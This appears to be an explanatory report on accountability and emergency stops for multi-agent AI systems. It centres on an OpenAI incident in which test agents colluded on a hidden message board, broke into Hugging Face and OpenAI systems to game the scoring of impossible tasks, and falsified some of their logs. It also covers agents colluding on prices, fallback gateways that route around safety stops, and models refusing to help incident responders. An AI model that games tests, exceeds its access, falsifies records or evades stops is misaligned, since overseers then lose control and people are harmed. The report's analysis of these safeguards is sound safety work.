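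By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down, but on 25 July OpenAI still had to stop training and inference related to the main model. The checkpoint found on 29 July had little traffic, so monitoring for activity could easily have missed it. To find such a copy reliably, a company needs a complete list of its saved models and where they run.

Safeguards in commercial models can also slow an emergency response, because an investigator's questions may resemble an attacker's. Tom's Hardware reports that American commercial models declined to help with the response to the attack on Hugging Face, and that responders used a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) instead. METR's investigators had similar problems with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without its cybersecurity filters.

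### Detection, interpretation, authority and reach

Cybersecurity specialist Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the incident a control failure because the models had not been fully contained. OpenAI emphasises that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. Both explanations can be true, but the unknown flaws don't explain why OpenAI failed to act on warnings it had already received.

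Detection failed most clearly between 8 and 19 July. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, but the software did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring, so the claim doesn't show how well the software would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack.

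In June and early July, OpenAI had enough information to be concerned but misjudged what it meant. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. The responders on 5 July found a serious breach but mainly treated it as a fault in one piece of software, which they repaired and reported to its developer. Their repairs did not deal with agents that were cooperating without permission and looking for ways around their restrictions.

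It is harder to tell whether unclear authority contributed. OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the agents but lacked permission. However, one team saw the activity in May, on-call staff assessed it in June, and different leaders handled the outage in July without knowing about the board. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests these responsibilities were not clear enough before.

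OpenAI also had no quick way to stop all the relevant agents wherever they were running. It is now building a tool that can halt them by type of work, type of agent or evaluation task. Such a tool would probably have shortened the response on 19 July once staff knew that ExploitGym was involved, but they would still have had to find that out by other means. The tool could also miss a checkpoint that wasn't on its list.

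### What an earlier stop could have prevented

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to new runs that started on or after 7 July. A stop in June would have helped only if OpenAI had then kept the evaluation or the model switched off until it understood the problem.

The restart on 7 July was therefore the more important decision. If OpenAI had kept the evaluation off, these agents would never have started and this intrusion would not have happened. We can't know whether the same model would have caused a similar incident in other work. In May, agents working on an unrelated task had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts, although OpenAI found no connection to the July attack.

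OpenAI also had time to act after the restart. The agents had a working message board by 16:01 on 8 July, and they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 60 hours later. Stopping the agents during those hours would have protected Hugging Face. Stopping them on 13 July would have been too late for that, but might have prevented some of the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI would also have had to remove the material the agents had left in storage, because agents on the second model later used it.

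Stopping early would have caused relatively little disruption, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main research model and no customers depended on it. Even a weak alarm could therefore have justified stopping, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI didn't report how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed, so we can't judge from the outcome alone whether the decision of 27 June was unreasonable at the time.

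### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, who can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

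The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff found the cause of the alert and let the run continue. The new rule would not have allowed that, because the alert was real. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July and staff had been paged at once, they would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But they would first have had to work out which activity to pause, and the rule would still fail if staff dismissed a real alert as false.

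Notifying staff and reaching a decision can take an hour, with 30 minutes for each step. In July the agents exchanged an average of about 580 messages and files an hour on their main board. OpenAI is therefore working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, and its long-term goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. When it published the report, OpenAI was also still developing its framework for matching responses to the severity of an incident.

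To address the agents' reasons for misbehaving, OpenAI also plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fake success on impossible tasks. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their results. A limit on how long agents could work might also have helped, since agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

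In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its security. When it published its findings on 26 August, some research was resuming under the new controls, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI attributes the tighter safeguards partly to Astra's abilities, so the incident was not the only reason for the delays.

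Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's test environment. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its report, as part of an investigation into the incident. Attorneys general in other states have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, which may help establish who knew about the warnings and why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

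## Who answers for what a group of agents has done?

When agents cause harm, as they did at OpenAI, "who is responsible?" can mean three things. Tracing establishes which agents and people did what, and in what order. Authority concerns who was entitled to make each decision, and liability concerns who must pay for the damage or face a penalty. A company can have complete records and still not know who had the authority to decide, and it may have to pay for a purchase that nobody there approved.

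### A bad purchase in which every step was allowed

Suppose the retailer's agents buy fans in five steps.

1. The purchasing director asks the orchestrator for fans by Friday, from suppliers with a safety certificate. The orchestrator passes this on to the team agent for household goods.
2. The team agent asks a search worker to list every supplier that can deliver by then. It leaves out the certificate rule because it only wants to see what is available.
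3. The search worker lists a new supplier at $15 a fan and notes that its certificate is pending.
4. An accounts worker opens an account with each supplier on the list. Its rules require a company registration and bank details, but not a certificate.
5. An ordering worker, which may spend up to $10,000 with any supplier that has an account, orders 600 fans for $9,000.

The supplier never gets its certificate, so the retailer can't sell the fans. Making a list and opening an account were harmless, and the order was within the limit. Tracing would reveal all five steps, and also that no person or agent ever decided to accept uncertified fans. The supplier delivered what the retailer's account ordered, so the retailer probably owes the $9,000 whatever its internal rules were.

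### Permissions that carry their own limits

To tell apart workers that share a supplier account, the retailer needs to give each agent its own identity and credential. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes a vault that keeps the real passwords and gives agents only references to them. If each worker has its own reference, the vault can record which one used the account, even though the supplier sees a single customer.

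An agent's identity shows who acted, but not how much authority it had. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats this as a separate problem, delegation. The usual principle is scope attenuation: each delegation may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. For example, the director lets the orchestrator spend $200,000 on certified goods. The orchestrator passes on $50,000 for household goods, and the team agent gives the ordering worker $10,000 for fans until Friday. The worker may still buy only certified goods, because no agent above it could remove that condition.

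*AgentCap* (2026) describes software that enforces this principle. When an agent delegates, it signs a new permission, which the software rejects if it is broader than the agent's own. Before each action, the software rechecks every signature from the acting agent back to the original grant and confirms that nobody has revoked a link in between. If the director withdraws the team agent's authority at 3:00 pm, the worker's order fails at 3:01, even though nobody has changed the worker's own permission.

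This would have stopped the purchase of uncertified fans. Shen and colleagues found that managing agents sometimes leave conditions out of written instructions. They can't leave them out of a signed permission. The gateway still needs a reliable list of certified products, and the original grant has to include the condition, because signatures only prevent later agents from widening a permission.

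Recording who delegated to whom doesn't by itself limit what agents can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about OAuth, a widely used standard that lets software act for a user. An OAuth extension can record a chain of parties acting for one another, but it doesn't reduce their authority at each link or account for what an agent has already done.

Agents working at the same time can together exceed a limit on total spending. Suppose $10,000 of the team's budget remains and two workers each try to place an $8,000 order. If the gateway checks both orders before recording either, both will go through. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the money as part of the check, so the later order would fail. The protocol looks up an agent's authority in the same record that the organisation uses for its employees, then issues a single-use credential.

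Revoking a permission should also not disrupt legitimate work. A worker that books lorries may serve both the household team and the toy team. In VERA, a system that the access control survey describes, the retailer could cut the household team's link to that worker while the toy team kept using it.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that a computing company let its customers run. The compiler had permission to write files in the directory where the company kept its billing records. A customer told it to save some output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its own permission to change a file that the customer had no permission to change.

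The same thing can happen between agents, for example when a worker that is no longer allowed to place orders passes one to a worker that still is. The order then appears in the log under the second worker's name, although the request came from an agent with no authority to buy. *AI Identity* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists the abuse of delegation chains and inherited roles among the main risks for agent applications.

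The remedy is to judge a request by the requester's authority instead of the deputy's. The second worker would have to submit the first worker's permission with the order, and the gateway would refuse the order because that permission no longer covers purchases. This check would not have prevented the uncertified order if the permissions had included no condition about certificates, since the search, accounts and ordering workers all acted within their permissions.

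### Records that agents cannot change

To reconstruct a purchase, an investigator needs to know which instruction led to each action. Every log entry should include the agent's identity, the permission it used and a reference to the instruction it was following. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the last service in a chain, such as a supplier's ordering system, must also be able to verify the whole path back to the original user.

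According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard yet lets every service do this. *AIP* (2026) proposes a protocol in which each delegation adds a block of 340 to 380 bytes to the permission. In a test with several agents, the protocol took up 0.086 percent of the total response time, and it rejected all 600 attacks its designers tried. Speed is therefore unlikely to prevent its use, but other people may think of attacks the designers didn't. Partial adoption may achieve little. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

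Agents must not be able to edit the log. The harness can send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes, and that the agents have no credentials for. Each entry can also contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an entry later creates a mismatch with the code in the next one.

These measures reveal later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. METR found that agents at OpenAI had falsified entries in about 7 percent of their records. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The retailer should therefore compare the agents' records with those of the gateway, the suppliers and the bank.

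### How accurately can software find the faulty step?

Even a complete and accurate log may be too long for a person to read, so researchers are developing software that searches logs for the cause of a failure. The usual target is the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which experts have marked the agent and step at fault. The logs average about 9 steps in the 126 runs where software assembled the team, and about 52 steps in the 58 where people designed it.

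Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a language model map which steps used earlier results, then follow the map backward from the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how errors spread, then ask a model whether correcting each suspected step would have prevented the failure. The table shows how often each method was right when it was not given the correct answer to the original task.

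| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

On the long logs, even the better method identifies the right step only about one time in three. On the short logs, Bakish and colleagues report that their method's answer falls within three steps of the right one in 84 percent of cases, but this is a loose test, because three steps either way covers most of a nine-step log.

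According to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), handoffs make the search difficult because related steps are far apart in the log, separated by other agents' work, and because agents repeat or reword information as they pass it on. Their method follows the handoffs back from the final result. The tests included 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, the number of actions the retailer's agents take in about 19 seconds. The method was about two to three percentage points more accurate than the best of ten other methods, and the model had to process much less text.

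The contents of the log also matter. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures along with all the input the agents had received. A model that could search these records and knew the correct answer to each task identified the agent at fault in 66 percent of cases and the step in 30 percent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Re-running the task from suspected steps raised step accuracy only to 33 percent. The retailer should therefore record the instructions and files each agent read as well as its actions.

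*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution scores on them were already close to the maximum, which suggests that handoffs between agents cause much of the difficulty in attribution. But high scores can also reflect how researchers labelled the failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents serving simulated customers. A rule that always blamed the last step, without reading the log, matched the labels 67 to 96 percent of the time. In most failures the agent had given up, and the labels marked the point where it did so. Re-running the tasks confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on such failures the rule did little better than chance.

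Experts also disagree about which steps were at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists who marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. It argues that several answers can be valid at once because people have different ideas of how the agents should have done the job.

The purchase of uncertified fans is one such case. By the usual definition, the decisive error was the team agent's request to the search worker, because including the certificate rule in it would have prevented the later steps. But Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the agent that was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, which would be the accounts worker if it was responsible for vetting suppliers. If no agent had that responsibility, the fault is in the design of the system. The software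 can suggest where an investigator should look, but people have to decide what each agent was supposed to do.

### Who may halt, restart and review

People also need clearly assigned roles. US rules for offshore oil and gas, adopted in 2013, make it easier to stop work than to restart it. Companies must let anyone on a platform stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed, and the company must put that decision in writing.

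The retailer could divide its decisions in a similar way:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Hold one order or pause one worker | Any buyer or reviewer, or the monitoring software |
| Stop a team or block a supplier login | The supervisor on duty |
| Stop the whole system | The director, or the supervisor on duty if she can't be reached within five minutes |
| Restart | The director, once a technician has confirmed that the cause is gone |
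| Review the incident | Someone outside the purchasing department |

Fewer people can order the wider halts because a mistaken one does more harm. The supervisor needs authority to act for the director so that the system can be stopped while the director is on a plane. The director shouldn't review the incident, since her own instructions may have contributed to it.

People can't exercise authority over agents without a control that works at the same scope. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who can use each control they recommend. A retailer that runs all its own agents can assign every decision in the table to its own staff.

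### Should the company protect people who halt in good faith?

A supervisor who stops the whole system may face blame for the lost sales. If she waits and the alarm is real, several people will probably share the blame. She therefore has a personal reason to wait, even when stopping the system would be better for the retailer.

In the earlier example of a rule for automatic halts, stopping the whole system was worthwhile when the chance that an alarm was real was above 28.6 percent. If the supervisor halts at alarms just above that level, about 71 percent of her halts will turn out to be unnecessary, even though each was the right decision at the time. If managers judge her by those outcomes, she will learn to wait until she is almost certain that an alarm is real.

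Protection from discipline could encourage careless halts, and some halts harm people outside the company, such as patients in a hospital that is waiting for supplies. The company should therefore judge a halt by what the employee knew when she made the decision. She would be protected if she had a reason she could explain, stayed within her authority and reported the halt promptly, but not if she was committing sabotage. The same standard should apply to someone who investigates an alarm and reasonably decides not to halt, or people would have an incentive to halt at every alarm. Even when an employee is protected, the retailer still has its own obligations and may have to compensate customers for late deliveries.

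### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Several people contributed indirectly to the purchase of uncertified fans. One wrote the rules for opening accounts, another set the $10,000 limit, and a third chose software that passes instructions between agents in ordinary prose. The same thing happens in government, where it is difficult to identify who is morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computer systems.

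The opposite danger is that one person takes all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, blaming the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened, protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve was stuck open, but an indicator on their control panel suggested that it was closed. The indicator showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve.

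Suppose the order for uncertified fans had been one of the 300 actions an hour that the retailer's staff check, and a reviewer had approved it. She would be easy to blame because her name is in the log, but she had only two minutes to check the order, and reviewers who answer many similar requests often miss dangerous ones. Before holding her responsible, the retailer should ask whether she had the information, time, authority and controls to prevent the purchase. If she didn't, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed her job.

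A careless operator is still at fault under Elish's idea. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have been watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but the criminal case covered only some of the causes the NTSB had found.

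### What agency law can and cannot do

The law already has rules for delegated decisions. In the common law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. If a human buyer orders fans within the authority her employer gave her, the employer has to pay. It may have to pay even when she exceeded that authority, if the employer gave the supplier good reason to think she was entitled to order.

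An AI agent is not a legal person and can't give the consent that this relationship requires, so a court may treat it as the company's tool instead. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but it supports the view that the retailer would have to pay for the fans.

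Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems that AI agents share with human ones. Agents may have information their principals lack, they use discretion in carrying out instructions, and they may not be loyal. With people, the usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these might not work for AI agents, because AI agents make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He concludes that governing them requires new technical and legal infrastructure to make their activities visible and support liability.

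Penalties are more likely to work on the people and companies that build and run AI agents than on the agents themselves. A human buyer for a retailer who breaks the rules may lose her job or have to pay damages, which gives her a reason to be careful. An AI agent doing the same work has no wages or property to lose. The retailer can shut it down or replace its model, which may prevent further harm but doesn't compensate anyone.

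Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law to software directly. They treat the law as a list of harms to avoid and look for technical ways to prevent them. Much online commerce already uses application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send another only certain kinds of request. A supplier's API could reject orders above a set amount. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to respect duties of loyalty, and they want agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

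Software limits are probably more dependable than penalties when somebody has defined in advance what an agent must not do. They would help less with the uncertified fans, because each request was valid on its own and the loss came from the combination. An agent that uses a web browser may also bypass the API. Liability is useful here because a retailer that has to pay for the remaining harm has a reason to improve its limits. But the model's developer has little reason to correct faults that only it can fix, unless the retailer can recover some of the cost from the developer.

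### Bringing in outside investigators

A company that investigates its own agents may be tempted to blame the software or a junior employee. Outside investigators can be more objective, but only if they have enough access and independence. METR published the terms of its work at OpenAI, so others can judge how much access and independence it had.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The parties agreed on a two-day visit, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period to examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The parties also agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested.

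These questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how well OpenAI investigated or what it planned to change.

The table compares these terms with the access METR recommends for a thorough investigation, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

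| Recommended access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that most of the agents used |
| Complete records or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 records, with a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | None, because training was outside the scope |
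| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators stand by their findings but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

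The records were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran some of the attacking agents. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

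This access was enough to reconstruct much of what the agents did, but the agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's staff should have acted sooner. On that point the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not check.

The NTSB is much more independent. It decides what to examine and can compel companies to provide evidence. US law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which keeps its investigations separate from decisions about who pays. A body with similar powers over AI incidents would not have needed OpenAI's permission to examine why the company let the run continue on 27 June and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

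## Who can intervene when the agents belong to different organisations?

The purchasing director can stop all 500 agents because they belong to the retailer, but she cannot stop a supplier's sales agent or a competitor's pricing agent. The retailer can refuse to deal with those agents, ask their owners to stop them, or ask a company whose services the agents need, such as a marketplace or a bank, to intervene.

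### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as at the retailer.
- Under federated governance, several organisations use agents under rules that all of them have accepted. They may agree on the rules together, or a marketplace may set them. Each organisation still controls only its own agents.
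- In open environments, agents meet on the internet without any common authority. Some owners may adopt the same standards voluntarily, but nobody can make the others follow them.

The tier depends on where an organisation uses its agents, and it can change without anyone noticing. If the fan supplier lets a sales agent answer its e-mail, the retailer's workers start negotiating with an agent that the retailer doesn't govern, even though the retailer has changed nothing.

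### One price rise in each tier

Suppose two online shops sell the same fan, and each has an agent that sets the price. The fan costs each shop $20, and each agent aims to maximise its own shop's profit.

| Prices | Fans sold per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops charge $30 | 100 each | $1,000 each |
| One shop cuts to $28 | 160 at the cheaper shop | $1,280 at the cheaper shop |
| Both shops charge $28 | 105 each | $840 each |
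| Both shops charge $35 | 90 each | $1,350 each |

A shop that cuts its price gains $280 on the first day. If the other shop matches the cut the next day, the first then earns $160 a day less than it did at $30, and by the third day it is worse off overall than if it had kept its price. If both shops raise the price to $35, each gains $350 a day. The agents can settle on the higher price by watching each other, without exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but language-model agents have also colluded in simulated markets.

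If the retailer owns both shops, the director can read both agents' logs, stop both agents and reset the price to $30. She can also have the harness reject any price above a ceiling.

If the shops are rivals on the same marketplace, the retailer can withdraw only its own agent. It has little reason to, because the high price earns it an extra $350 a day at its customers' expense. The marketplace can see both shops' prices and suspend both agents. It can also require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning and withdraw any agent that works out such a strategy. But the marketplace needs more evidence than matching prices, because honest sellers will also raise their prices together if the factory price of fans goes up. It may also hesitate to act if it earns a commission on every sale.

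If each shop has its own website, the agents can still read each other's public prices, but no marketplace can suspend them. Each shop can stop its own agent. A model or cloud provider could cut one off, but it would see only part of the pattern and might not recognise it as collusion. Stopping both agents may not bring the price down, because a third shop's agent may have learned to treat $35 as normal. Reid and colleagues regard such lasting influence as a plausible danger that nobody has yet observed at scale.

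### What each party can stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) is a guide to emergency shutdown from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a way of stopping an AI system. The intervention owner may be a different company from the one that developed or owns the system. The table applies this idea to an agent that deals with other organisations.

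| Party | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, the company that runs the agent | The agent's program, tasks and permissions | Other companies' agents, and deals they have already accepted |
| Counterparty, the company that the agent deals with | Messages, orders and logins on its own systems | The agent itself, which can go elsewhere |
| Marketplace | Accounts, listings and trades on its platform | The same agent on other sites or by e-mail |
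| Model provider | Use of the model through its servers | Other providers' models, and copies that others run |
| Cloud provider | Machines and connections that it rents out | Agents on other clouds or on their owner's computers |
| Identity service | New and renewed credentials | Dealings with anyone who doesn't check credentials |
| Payment service | Payments through its network | Free actions, and payments by other means |

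Each party can act narrowly or broadly. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre, and blocking one network address with blocking many. Acting narrowly requires more information. A cloud provider that does not know which machines run an agent may have to interrupt other customers to shut it down.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) call cutting off grid electricity "at best a weak backstop". Officials may struggle to find the building where the agent is running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

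Payment services are becoming better able to intervene. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, which lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A bank could use this information to block an agent's purchases while still letting the cardholder use the card. Blocking purchases wouldn't stop an agent that causes harm without buying anything.

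### Refusing an agent or stopping it at its source

An organisation that blocks an agent from its own systems protects only itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of its systems, but the agents kept running and were attacking OpenAI's own systems six days later. If a faulty agent sends false orders to 200 suppliers, each supplier has to recognise and reject them. The agent's owner could protect all 200 by stopping the agent.

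A supplier that wants the agent stopped at its source has to find the organisation that owns it and persuade someone there to act. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions to answer before anyone orders a shutdown: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. Answering these questions can take days. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause.

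Refusing the agent is the better first step because the supplier can do it at once, without knowing who owns the agent. But a strict filter may turn away honest customers' agents, and an agent that doesn't declare itself may get in through the page meant for people.

Reid and colleagues advise companies in open environments to treat every unknown agent as untrusted, and to decide beforehand how much to risk on it and what behaviour will make them stop dealing with it. If the retailer's workers may spend at most $500 with each unknown seller, and may have open orders with at most 20 such sellers at a time, the retailer can lose at most $10,000 on those orders.

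Neither kind of stop reverses a deal that another company has accepted. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. To cancel the deal, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cancellation window would help too, but the seller would have to agree to it and wait before shipping the goods.

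### How a model provider shuts off a model

An agent's requests to a commercial model usually carry a key that identifies the customer's account. The provider can reject all requests with that key, all requests from one company, or all requests for a particular model. It may do so on its own initiative or under a government order. A California panel proposed this kind of order in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

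This is a powerful control because it works wherever the agent is running and doesn't need its owner's cooperation. Choosing which agents to block is harder, because the provider sees requests and replies but may not see what happens at the supplier or the bank. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between the company that provides a model, the company that builds a system with it and the company that uses the system. If all 500 of the retailer's agents share one key, and the provider can't tell which of them is sending false orders, it may have to block them all. If the retailer rents its agents from a software company that uses one key for all its customers, blocking that key stops the other customers' agents too.

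Withdrawing the whole model affects even more people. A fault at one company could then stop purchasing at a retailer whose agents were working properly, and halt transfers between warehouses partway through. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of a software vendor, warns that such a withdrawal can do more damage than the incident.

Staff could take over only a little of the work. If one in 20 of the 30,000 actions an hour is urgent, and each urgent action takes a person two minutes, the retailer would need 50 people working without a break. It should therefore decide in advance which purchases can't wait and keep enough trained staff to handle them.

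### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

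CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic decided it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, probably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would let a provider carry out a similar order more narrowly, but would also require it to collect more information about its users.

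Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the government for using blunt tools and argues that it has no trusted process for evaluating such risks or responding proportionately. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the government and Anthropic settled the start and end of the controls without notifying or consulting commercial customers. The Commerce Department also kept the right to reimpose the controls, without defining when it would do so.

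Some critics doubt that the suspension made anyone safer. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Anthropic gave the research behind the dispute to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist. She concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Anthropic had chosen her, and the government may have had information that she didn't see. But the episode shows that a few people can interrupt work around the world for reasons that those affected can't examine.

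The suspension is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a model from all its customers, but weaker evidence that doing so would contain a dangerous group of agents, because the directive dealt with who could use the models, not with agents already causing harm.

### When agents switch to another model

Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so customers could move their agents to one of them. Many companies prepare for outages by automating this step. If the first model doesn't respond, a gateway sends the same conversation to a second model, perhaps from another provider, and the agent keeps its plan, tools and logins.

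Such a fallback keeps a business running during an outage, but it can also defeat a safety stop. If a provider blocks a worker that is acting on a false instruction to pay a stranger, the gateway treats the block as an outage and sends the same instruction to the second model, which may make the payment.

As with leases, it helps to distinguish a refusal from an outage. If providers returned a distinct error message for safety stops, the gateway could pause the agent until a person had examined it. This works only if the deployer configures the gateway properly, and a deployer that wants to evade the stop can ignore the message. Enforcing the stop against an unwilling deployer would require other providers to block the same customer, or a cloud or payment service to act.

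### Why nobody can recall an openly released model

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it. An agent running on a downloaded copy doesn't contact the developer's servers, so the developer can't stop it by rejecting its requests. The developer can delete the files from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't delete copies that people already have. A corrected version helps only if those people choose to install it.

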